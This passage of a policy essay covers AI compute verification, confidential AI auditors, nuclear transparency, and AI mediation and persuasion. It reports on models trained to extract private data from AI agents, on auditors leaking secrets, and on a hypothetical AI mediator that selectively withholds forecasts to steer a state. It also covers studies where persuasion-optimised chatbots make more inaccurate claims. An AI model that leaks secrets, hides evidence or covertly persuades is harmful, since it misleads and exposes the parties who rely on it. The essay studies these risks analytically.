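Simple counters that chips already provide can also help detect AI training. A program described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used them to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The method works only if the chip's owner cannot fake the counters, so it would need secure hardware.

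### Ways to reveal less

Daley mainly proposes designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else. The inspected party should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Location checks on exported chips come fairly close to this, since the inspector mainly needs to know whether a chip is within range. Answering most questions about AI development requires more information.

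One approach is a confidential AI auditor, like the one in the fishery. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a language model that runs inside secure hardware, examines private files and answers an outsider's questions with signed verdicts. A limit on questions keeps leakage to about 80 bits per session, as much as 80 yes-or-no answers can convey. That is far too little to copy a large program, but enough to reveal a nine-digit number (30 bits) or the day of the year on which a laboratory will start its next training run (fewer than nine bits). Weekly sessions could leak up to 4,160 bits in a year.

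An AI auditor that writes in ordinary prose may unintentionally leak secrets. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested seven language models by giving them a secret word and asking them to write stories without mentioning it. The word never appeared in the stories, but a model shown a story and two candidate words could identify the secret up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Instructions to hide the secret better reduced the leakage but did not end it. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters did not leak, but larger ones did, so more capable auditors may be more likely to leak.

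Attackers can train a model to extract private information from AI agents. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), one such model extracted complete Social Security numbers from agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI auditor limited to a few fixed replies should be safer, though less useful when the evidence is ambiguous. Testing cannot fully settle whether an auditor is safe, because a limited set of tests can miss every leak (*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, 2026).

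The parties also need to know that nobody has replaced the auditor. Cryptographic attestation lets secure hardware sign a statement that a particular model received particular inputs and produced a particular answer. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a second model also judges whether the answer leaks private information, and the hardware signs that judgement too. The signature proves which model made the judgement, but the judgement may still be wrong. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, point out that an AI delegate entering such an environment has no built-in way to tell whether the environment is secure, and has to rely on the evidence in its prompt.

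Rival states may not trust the same chips. China, for example, has an obvious reason to doubt verification that relies on American hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap a data centre's network cables, along with physical monitoring and repeatedly re-running the work to check that the results match. This removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but it exposes the laboratory's traffic and workloads to the monitoring system, which must therefore be secure.

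Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid much of this, because they let one party prove a statement, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else. The network-tap design would include them only once they become practical. Even then, the parties would have to choose the statement carefully. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if only one possible system fits the public description, anyone can work out the secret from it. The proofs also suit exact claims better than questions such as whether a laboratory has been careful.

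Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He doesn't think it shows that a whole monitoring system could protect secrets from a hostile state. Safeguards on the official channel also don't stop intelligence agencies from combining its reports with information from other sources.

### Who should inspect

A trusted third party could see everything and report only whether each side is complying, which Coe and Vaynman say would in principle remove the trade-off. UNSCOM was supposed to be such a third party, so calling an inspectorate neutral is not enough to make it trustworthy. A jointly run inspectorate would at least let each side appoint staff, examine the equipment and see what leaves the building, but it would also give each side ways to delay an inspection or dispute a finding. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla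 and colleagues (2026) find that institutions have had a disproportionately large role in inspections between adversaries. They recommend starting with governments that oversee AI laboratories under two-party arrangements, while building wider institutions for later.

A more ambitious proposal in AMC Insights (2026) would create a global network that monitors power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, and triggers inspections automatically when something looks odd. Automatic inspections make sense because, under past treaties, states did not formally demand an inspection when a great power backed the suspected violator. However, the network would collect data about so many companies and people who had made no promise about AI that verification would require something close to surveillance. The parties could reduce this danger by keeping the raw data within each country and sending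 the inspectorate only the alerts, but the inspectorate would then have to trust each country to report them.

### Dutch benefit claimants

Few people who depend on benefits can refuse the conditions in the way that a state can refuse to sign a treaty. Dutch claimants have to report facts such as their income and who they live with, and officials may check these reports. In 2014, the Netherlands gave a legal basis to a much broader system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). It could combine 17 categories of government data, including records of work, taxes, property, education, debts and health insurance, to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud.

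Officials used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, where it could examine residents nobody suspected of anything. The law did not require the government to tell people that the system had processed their data or marked them as a risk. The government also kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters might otherwise adapt to it. In February 2020, a court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but ruled that the law violated the right to private life. The court found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified.

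SyRI limited disclosure by replacing names with codes while it combined the data and revealing identities only for people it flagged. A confidential AI auditor could let even fewer officials see anyone's records. But it would still let the government search the records of people who had not agreed to it, using criteria they could neither see nor challenge. The residents would have gained more from a rule that limited each check to the facts a claimant had reported, and from a right to see and contest the result.

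## Does transparency help weaker or stronger states?

The Dutch government could search the records of benefit claimants, who could not examine the system used to judge them. States can use treaties to share information more evenly. Weaker states may gain the most from this because they have few satellites or spies of their own, but they also depend more on hiding and can often do less with what they learn.

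Suppose a neutral body publishes the position of every ship and missile belonging to two states, Arden and the weaker Calder. Calder, which has only one patrol plane, discovers that Arden's trawlers enter its waters at night, and it shows the evidence to Arden's voters and trading partners. Arden learns little about Calder's ships because it could already see them by satellite. But it also learns the locations of the 20 truck-mounted missiles that Calder hides in forests to deter Arden's navy. Arden has the aircraft to destroy those missiles, while Calder could not destroy Arden's much larger force even if it knew every position.

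### Twenty missiles and a thousand

Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each missile, independently of the others, and destroys every missile it finds. A state with 20 missiles keeps one on average and has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of losing them all. A state with 1,000 missiles keeps 50 on average and has almost no chance of losing them all.

| Chance of finding each missile | Average survivors out of 20 | Chance that none of the 20 survive | Average survivors out of 1,000 |
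|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% | 200 |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 100 |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 50 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 10 |

A state that wants less than a 1% chance of losing all its missiles needs 90 of them if the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, and 459 if that chance is 99%. Better sensors therefore force a small state to build many more missiles or accept a much greater risk.

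If all of a state's missiles use the same camouflage, an AI system that learns to recognise it might find them all at once. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding every missile and a 5% chance of finding none, so a state with a large arsenal is as likely to lose its whole force as a state with a small one. A large arsenal therefore protects its owner only if the missiles do not share a weakness and are spread out. Britain and France each normally keep at least one missile submarine at sea, and an attacker that had destroyed the others in port might need to find only one more.

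Even a vulnerable arsenal may deter an attack, though *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* calls this view optimistic. At 95% detection, the attacker still faces a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 missiles survives, and few governments would risk losing a city at those odds. Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* cites North Korea, whose small arsenal has deterred the United States. But at 99% detection, the chance that any survive falls to 18%, and a leader who thought nuclear war was about to start anyway might take that risk.

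Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that small nuclear powers have always had doubtful protection, yet no great power able to strike first has launched a disarming strike in a crisis with one of them. This record is reassuring about war, but a stronger state can dominate a weaker one without attacking it. If both governments know that Arden could probably disarm Calder, Calder has a reason to give way in a fishing dispute, even if Arden never mentions its missiles.

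### How hard it is to hide

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology is weakening every main way of protecting nuclear weapons except having many of them, and that arsenal cuts have weakened that protection too. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Two of the 2017 warheads would have a 99% chance of destroying the silo if their failures were independent. Better sensors also make it harder to hide missiles on trucks and submarines.

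Lieber and Press expect these trends to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear states, because the strongest have the resources to protect their own forces while threatening everyone else's. They also warn that further disarmament could be dangerous because it leaves an attacker fewer targets to destroy.

Lieber and Press's evidence about mobile missiles comes from modelling the share of North Korea's road network that sensors could watch. Ludvik notes that they acknowledge the result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), their argument also assumes that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping to fill the gaps. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in that time, so the aircraft would have to do much of the tracking. In *New Era or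 New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable. If all these critics are right, the danger falls even more heavily on small states.

Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 gives a rough idea of what a well-prepared attacker can do. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling in drones. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Israel claims to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the waves that followed. That was a great success against conventional missiles, but an attacker that destroyed only a third of 20 nuclear missiles would leave about 13.

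CSIS also modelled an American nuclear strike on China in the 2030s. Even if China had a much larger mobile force and put it on high alert, it might be left with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads. China is not a weak state, but it relies heavily on missiles that must stay hidden. CSIS still thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit this vulnerability, partly because it would need to keep enough weapons to deter Russia.

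AI matters here because people cannot search continuous images of a whole country quickly enough to follow a truck carrying a missile. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, thinks AI analysis of images from large groups of satellites might eventually make this possible, and that such tracking would become credible against North Korea before Russia or China. A country trying to hide its missiles could respond with decoys and tunnels, or by jamming the satellites. It might also prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous. Chyba points out that it might do this even if the tracking did not work well.

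*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large AI lead could design and build military equipment much more cheaply than its rival. In one example, a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor needed to stop it costs 10 million, so a poor state can defeat a rich one's defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to 100,000 dollars, the poor state would run out of money first. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* is more sceptical, arguing that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment in a vast and noisy ocean, and that AI does not remove that difficulty.

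Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, expects any one country's advantage to be temporary. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she predicts that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France will gain the ability to find one another's hidden forces at roughly the same time, perhaps in 20 or 25 years. She calls this "transparency parity" and thinks it could even be stabilising, because all five would be equally vulnerable.

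The table suggests that equal transparency can favor the stronger state. If one state has 1,000 missiles and another has 20, and each finds 95% of the other's, the first still has 50 hidden missiles and the second has one. Gottemoeller also proposes that nuclear states agree not to target each other's retaliatory forces. This would help the states with the smallest forces most, so those with the largest may be reluctant to sign. The agreement would also be hard to verify, since a state can retarget its missiles without outsiders noticing.

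### Flights and seismographs for everyone

Weaker states have done better when the information concerned things that were hard to hide. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let more than 30 countries in Europe and North America, including Russia, fly unarmed planes over one another's territory. The cameras could show objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Officials from the country being flown over could inspect the plane and ride along, and every member could get copies of the pictures from any flight. A country without satellites could therefore see for itself whether troops were gathering across its border.

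The United States already had better pictures from its satellites than from flights under the Open Skies Treaty. It left the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left the following year. The other members could still fly over one another, but not over Russia, which most of them wanted to watch. The treaty gave weaker states information they could not get elsewhere, but it depended on stronger ones that needed it much less.

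The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has about 300 stations around the world, which detect vibrations from explosions in the ground, sea and air, and test the air for radioactive particles. A centre in Vienna sends member states both the raw data and bulletins of its own analysis. A country with only one seismologist can therefore use the centre's analysis, and a country that distrusts the centre can check it against the data.

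The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, which shows that shared monitoring can expose a weak state as readily as a strong one. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, and members therefore cannot yet request on-site inspections. They also have to decide for themselves whether an explosion was a nuclear test and how to respond.

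### Publicity in the South China Sea

The Philippines has tried to use exposure against China, a much stronger neighbour. China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters where the Philippines has the right to fish and drill under a 2016 arbitration ruling that China rejects. Since 2023, Philippine agencies have quickly released photographs and videos of clashes with Chinese ships and taken journalists on patrols. According to Radio Free Asia's *Viral moment for Manila showcases South China Sea dispute* (2026), this "assertive transparency" is meant to put China's conduct on record and win support at home and abroad.

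Early reviews of the Philippines' campaign were good. Koh wrote in *How Philippines’ South China Sea ‘name and shame’ strategy* that it had put Beijing on the defensive and that China had not yet retaliated economically. The Manila Times (2024) reported that a study by the Stratbase ADR Institute, a Philippine think tank, had called the campaign a "game changer". But Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the campaign was not changing China's behaviour, although the previous president's friendlier approach had not changed it either.

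Later ship counts support the sceptics. AMTI, a CSIS project that tracks ships by their location signals, counted 1,652 ship-days (one ship present for one day) of Chinese coast guard patrols across six disputed areas in 2023 and 1,939 in 2024. The true totals are probably higher because ships do not always transmit their location. At Scarborough Shoal, a rich fishing ground that China seized in 2012, AMTI counted 516 ship-days in 2024, 1,099 in 2025 and 933 in the first half of 2026. The average number of Chinese ships there each day rose from between one and two in 2024 to about five in the first half of 2026.

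China did ease off in some places. In July 2024, China and the Philippines agreed to reduce tensions at Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippines keeps a small garrison. The Maritime Executive's *AMTI* reports that Chinese patrols fell in 2025 there and at three other former hot spots, apparently because China needed the ships at Scarborough and at Sabina Shoal, another disputed reef. Publicity may have helped bring about the agreement, but AMTI found that Scarborough then became the main flashpoint. In July 2026, by the Philippine coast guard's account, a Chinese ship there came within seven metres of a Philippine vessel. Oliquino (2026), in *U.S. Urges China to Halt Unauthorized Maritime Research in Philippine Waters*, reported another water-cannon attack on a Philippine patrol vessel in December.

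Nobody knows what China would have done without the campaign, so the counts don't prove that the campaign had no effect, only that China was willing to put up with the publicity. Shame works poorly against a government that openly defends what it is doing. One researcher quoted by Radio Free Asia observes that a video from sea can reveal conduct outsiders would not otherwise see, whereas China openly rejected the ruling.

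The campaign has been more useful for winning support from other countries. In July 2026, 13 countries joined the Philippines in reaffirming the ruling, though much of that support predated the campaign. But The Star's *Bully vs sovereignty* (2026) describes unease about the campaign among other Southeast Asian governments that prefer quiet diplomacy. Koh told BusinessWorld that they were reluctant to copy Manila because of their trade with China. The Philippines may therefore have to rely more on the United States, which could punish China but will also expect something from its ally in return.

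### Satellites and serious conflicts

There is better statistical evidence that transparency can prevent wars. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) examined which pairs of countries had military disputes with many casualties between 1950 and 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. The result held after they accounted for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, as they explain in an article for the Lowy Institute.

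Their main explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. An army has to assemble before it invades, and a target that sees this can prepare. Unlike human spies, satellites still work when everyone knows about them. A government can therefore tell its rival that it is watching, and the rival may call off the attack.

The countries that could afford satellites during those years were unusual in other ways, and statistical controls may not account for all of those differences. The study also covers only about a decade in which good commercial images were widely available, so it is better evidence about owning satellites than about buying or sharing images. Warning also does not always deter an attack. Writing for Good Authority, Early and Gartzke argued that Russia could not secretly invade a larger part of Ukraine. They were right about the secrecy, but Russia still invaded in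 February 2022, after the world had watched its army gather for months.

More peace does not necessarily make weaker states better off. Early and Gartzke argue that visible military advantages usually lead to concessions rather than war. If Arden's satellites make it obvious that Borey would lose a war, Borey may hand over the fishing grounds without a fight. Both sides avoid casualties, and the dispute never enters the data, but Borey has still lost the grounds.

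### Seeing and acting

Weaker states no longer have to build satellites to benefit from them. In 1986, after the Soviet government played down rumours of a nuclear leak, news outlets showed pictures of Chernobyl from an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one (Wilson 2021). By 2018, 38 countries had reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites, according to a US Air Force report that Wilson cites. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) point out in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that private satellite owners can now publish information that only governments could once reveal.

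But a state that buys satellite images depends on the seller. Iraq was buying them from France when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and France then stopped selling. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* describes how this gave the United States a temporary monopoly on watching the battlefield from space. A country defending itself can also lose access in the same way, as Ukraine briefly did in 2025.

A buyer also has to make sense of the pictures. According to Chyba, the company Planet photographs all the world's land every day at a resolution of three to five metres. At four metres, that is about nine trillion pixels a day. A country with hardly any analysts could use AI to search the pictures, which should narrow the gap between Calder and Arden. But if Arden has a much better model, it may find things in the same pictures that Calder misses. A shared centre like the one in Vienna reduces this advantage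 by giving everyone the same finished analysis.

The ability to punish probably matters most. As in the sonar pact, detection does not deter a state that gains more from a violation than others can make it lose. If Arden gains far more from fishing illegally in Calder's waters than it loses from bad publicity, it will keep fishing even if Calder films every boat. The films would help Calder much more if a tribunal could impose a large fine and make Arden pay it.

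Mutual inspection helps too, but equal rights to inspect can still expose states unequally. A rule that reveals shipyards, large troop movements or giant data centres mostly affects states that have them, while one that reveals where missiles are hidden mostly harms states that depend on hiding them to survive. Weaker states should therefore care at least as much about what a treaty covers as about whether it treats every member alike.

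States could also limit the sensors. Chyba suggests they might avoid building groups of satellites large enough to track mobile missiles, since their numbers and orbits are easy to verify. But the same satellites could warn a small country that its neighbour was preparing to invade, so a limit that protects Calder's missiles might leave its border less well watched.

### An off switch for every member

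Monitoring advanced AI is promising for weaker states, because the largest projects need huge data centres that only a few countries have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that great powers will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter each other from using AI to seek dominance, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This deterrence would do little for states without capable spies and hackers.

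Some proposals would give similar powers to every member of a treaty. Members would put most of their advanced chips in a few sites run by an international organisation. Each member could monitor the work there, and a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off even if the organisation objected. This comes close to what Pettit asks for, because the states subject to these powers would share control of them.

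The number of votes needed to switch off the chips would matter a great deal. If any one of 50 members could do it, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or out of spite, there would be at least one needless shutdown in 64% of years. Foreign powers could also bribe a member to do it, as they did in Poland's old parliament, where from the seventeenth century a single deputy could end a session.

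If 15 of the 50 votes were enough to stop a project, accidents would be much rarer. To protect a dangerous project, a leading state would have to keep 36 members from voting against it, which would be hard even for a hegemon. But any 15 members could also stop useful work, or threaten to unless the others paid them. A great power might gather 15 dependent states to do the same, so a low threshold protects weak states only if they can vote freely.

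A member also has to be able to cope with a shutdown. If Calder's hospitals rely on the shared chips and Arden has its own reserve, Arden can vote to switch the shared chips off much more easily than Calder can. Calder would also have trouble using its monitoring rights if the organisation supplied the only AI that could understand the records, because Calder would be checking the organisation with the organisation's own tools. Calder would need independent models and trained inspectors as much as it needs its vote.

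As a last resort, some versions would let members destroy the sites with missiles if the organisation fell into the wrong hands. Only a few members could do this, and they are the members that least need protection. The others would rely on those few to attack for everyone's benefit.

It may also be hard to get the leading country to join. Pimpale argues that a leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the country in second place. The leader might still sign if it were unsure of its lead, feared sabotage or worried about losing control of its own AI. Weaker states would have some bargaining power if they supplied parts or equipment that the leader needed.

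If such a treaty came about, its effects on weaker states could change as technology improved. At first, a limit on computing power might bring only a handful of American and Chinese data centres under inspection. As developers learned to do more with fewer chips, the organisation would have good reason to lower the limit, and its inspectors might eventually want to enter a university in Borey. Borey could ask in advance for a rule that inspections become more demanding as a country's total computing power grows, so that the largest developers always have to reveal the most.

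## Mediation and hidden persuasion

States would probably use a mediator to negotiate a rule like the one Borey wants, and the mediator could influence what they agree to. Mediation means helping parties find terms they would accept with full information, while persuasion means moving them towards terms someone else has chosen. Open persuasion is a normal part of negotiating, since everyone expects Arden's ambassador to argue for Arden. Hidden persuasion comes from someone who claims to be neutral, so the listener has no reason to discount it.

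"Full information" can't include the other side's reservation price, which the mediator has to keep secret. But Calder needs to know how the proposed terms would affect it. The test is whether Calder would still sign if it knew everything the mediator knew about those effects.

A mediator can fail this test without lying. Suppose it holds twelve forecasts of the cod stock, and two of them predict a collapse in the eastern grounds. To get Calder to accept those grounds, it can show Calder only three of the other ten. Every figure Calder sees is genuine, but Calder has no way to know that the two forecasts of collapse exist. If the mediator talks to each state in private, it can also show those two forecasts to Arden, and neither state will know what the other has seen.

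### Advice that works even when the listener knows it is slanted

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a party is not safe from persuasion just because it knows how the mediator chooses what to say.

Suppose 30 of every 100 deals that Calder could sign would be good for it, but it cannot tell which. It accepts a deal only if the deal is at least 50% likely to be good, so without advice it refuses them all. A mediator can tell good deals from bad ones but aims for as many signatures as possible, perhaps because its owner earns a fee on each. If the mediator recommended only the good deals, Calder would sign 30, so it recommends all 30 good deals and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Calder knows this rule but still signs all 60, because half of the recommended deals are good, which just meets its standard.

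In the original version, a prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses to use and must report the results honestly. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but still convicts 60% of all defendants.

If each good deal earns Calder 10 million dollars and each bad one costs it 10 million, honest advice would earn it 300 million over the 100 deals. The slanted advice earns it nothing, because the losses from 30 bad deals cancel out the gains from 30 good ones. Calder is no worse off than if it had refused every deal, but the mediator has used the whole value of the information for its own purposes.

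More generally, if a share *p* of deals are good and the party insists on a probability of at least *t*, where *t* is larger than *p*, the mediator can get it to accept *p*/*t* of all deals. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If Calder insisted on 75%, the mediator could get it to accept only one in seven of the bad deals. Calder would sign 40 deals and earn 200 million. A party known to be hard to please therefore forces the mediator to reveal more. But Calder would have to turn down deals that it thought were probably good, and its ministers might not have the nerve to do that.

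If 60% of deals were good instead, Calder would sign every one without advice, so the mediator would do best by telling Calder nothing.

The model assumes that the mediator follows its rule and cannot hide or change a result after obtaining it. Real mediators face fewer constraints, and the parties rarely know the mediator's rules. The model therefore shows how much power a mediator still has under unusually strict conditions.

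### When a biased mediator is easier to believe

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2002) argues that a mediator who doesn't care who gets what may be useless for one of the most important jobs in a crisis, which is telling one side whether the other will fight. If so, choosing such a mediator, the obvious remedy for bias, has a drawback.

Suppose Calder is deciding whether to demand a large quota or a modest one. A modest demand carries no risk of conflict. If Calder makes a large demand, there is a 10% chance that Arden responds with force if Arden is reluctant to fight, and a 60% chance if Arden is willing. The mediator has found out which is true. It cares only about peace and would lose 20 points in a conflict. Even if Arden is reluctant, encouraging a large demand would lose the mediator 2 points on average, so it will always say that Arden is willing to fight. Calder can work this out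 and ignores the warning.

Now suppose the mediator also gains 10 points if Calder gets the large quota. If Arden is reluctant, encouraging the large demand earns the mediator 7 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20). If Arden is willing, encouraging it loses the mediator 8 points on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20). This mediator does best by telling the truth, so Calder can believe it when it advises restraint. A mediator with too much bias would lose this credibility. If it gained 40 points from a large quota, it would encourage the large demand regardless of what it knew about Arden.

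Kydd's examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the islands. Their leader, General Galtieri, replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept a deal on Kosovo, partly by warning him that NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so Milošević had reason to believe the warning.

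The two cases fit the theory but do not test its most surprising claim, that people would distrust even a neutral mediator. Haig sympathised with Britain, so his failure shows only that people distrust a mediator who favours their opponent. Milošević had just been through weeks of bombing, which may have convinced him more than Chernomyrdin did.

Kydd's model covers a single dispute. An AI mediator that handled thousands might tell the truth to protect its record, but that record would be hard to check. If Calder backs down after a warning, nobody finds out whether Arden would have fought.

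Arden might accept a mediator that favours Calder because refusing could look like an attempt to hide weakness. But accurate information does not always keep the peace. If Calder had been planning a modest demand, learning that Arden was reluctant to fight could tempt it to ask for more, which would make war more likely.

Kydd's argument supports bias in a mediator only when the bias is open. Calder can believe the friendly mediator only because it knows whose side the mediator is on. If Calder wrongly thought a mediator favoured it, the same trust would make Calder easy to deceive.

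### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach understanding through discussion. Its developers described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

Each person in a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election. The group then votes on the leading statements and writes criticisms of the winner, which the system follows with revised statements for another vote. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

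The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. They also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference, but the machine was also faster than human mediators, taking seconds rather than minutes.

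This comes fairly close to mediation as defined here, because participants can criticise and reject the drafts. But whoever runs the system still decides how to combine participants' scores. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that an earlier version could maximise either the group's total approval or the approval of its unhappiest member. Suppose five people score one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another statement 6 each. The first wins on total approval, by 37 to 30, while the second wins on the lowest score, by 6 to 1. Both rules are defensible, so an operator who knew roughly what people thought could choose the rule that favoured its preferred statement.

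The system also changed how it weighted minority views. It gave majority and minority views their proportional weight in the first statements, but Tessler and colleagues report that it tended to give minority views extra weight after the criticisms. Some people would welcome this change, though a participant who read only the final statement would not know about it.

Critics object to the goal as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, since he did not think discussion should aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data, the target and the counting rule all contain a view of what deliberation is for. These criticisms matter more for treaties than for opinion statements, because a state that signs a slanted quota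 may be bound by it for decades, while a group that agrees on a slightly slanted paragraph about the voting age loses little.

### How persuasive AI can be when it tries

The Habermas Machine's developers were not trying to push people towards a particular view. Other researchers have measured the effects of AI that argues for one assigned position. Their experiments concern persuasion in general, not mediation, because the AI had no second party to satisfy.

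In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than political video advertisements typically do. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People who thought they were talking to a neutral mediator might be less guarded, though nobody has shown this.

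*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and choosing the best instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. After persuasion training, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so groups other than the biggest companies can also have highly persuasive models.

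Models were most persuasive when instructed to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but this instruction also made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions and 62% under this one. Across the experiments, the average combination of model, training and instructions moved people's views by 9.4 points, and 16% of its claims were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations moved views by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

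The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This suggests that a mediator could persuade people just as effectively with true claims, if it had enough of them. A fact-checker would therefore not necessarily detect the persuasion.

A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on which side it is arguing for. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that chatbots got more facts wrong when they supported right-wing positions. An AI mediator with the same flaw might summarise both parties' cases in good faith and still support one with worse evidence.

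Newer models can persuade people better than experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested them against elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. If this carries over to mediation, limiting the length and speed of an AI mediator's messages would be a simple safeguard. It would reduce the AI's influence but not remove it, since the debaters were persuasive too.

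Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

The effects faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for mediation than for distant elections, because an agreement can remain binding after its signatories have changed their minds. But diplomats should be harder to persuade than the survey participants, who had no advisers and little at stake.

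### Slants that nobody may have intended

An AI system can also change what people decide when its instructions do not favour any outcome. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide money among charities. Their decisions determined how the researchers gave away $7,200. Each group had three five-minute discussions. In the larger of two studies, one discussion had no AI, one had an AI that summarised, and one had an AI that asked questions when the group seemed to agree too quickly or gave no reasons.

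The AI did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups nearly agreed anyway. But it changed where some of the money went. Compared with having no AI, the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the questioning AI and 3.8 points smaller with the summarising AI. The transcripts suggest that the AI often repeated an unusual proposal from one member, which made it seem more important and gave the others a number to start from.

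Parisi and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because they had not designed the experiment to test it. With nine charities and two kinds of AI, there were 18 comparisons, any of which could have looked significant by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but it is weak evidence of which way an AI would push a group in another discussion. It also doesn't show that the groups made worse decisions, since nobody knows what they would have chosen with full information.

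People preferred having the AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But their speaking turns were about as unequal as before, and the three people together spoke slightly less. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI influenced the result. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to check whether a mediator is neutral.

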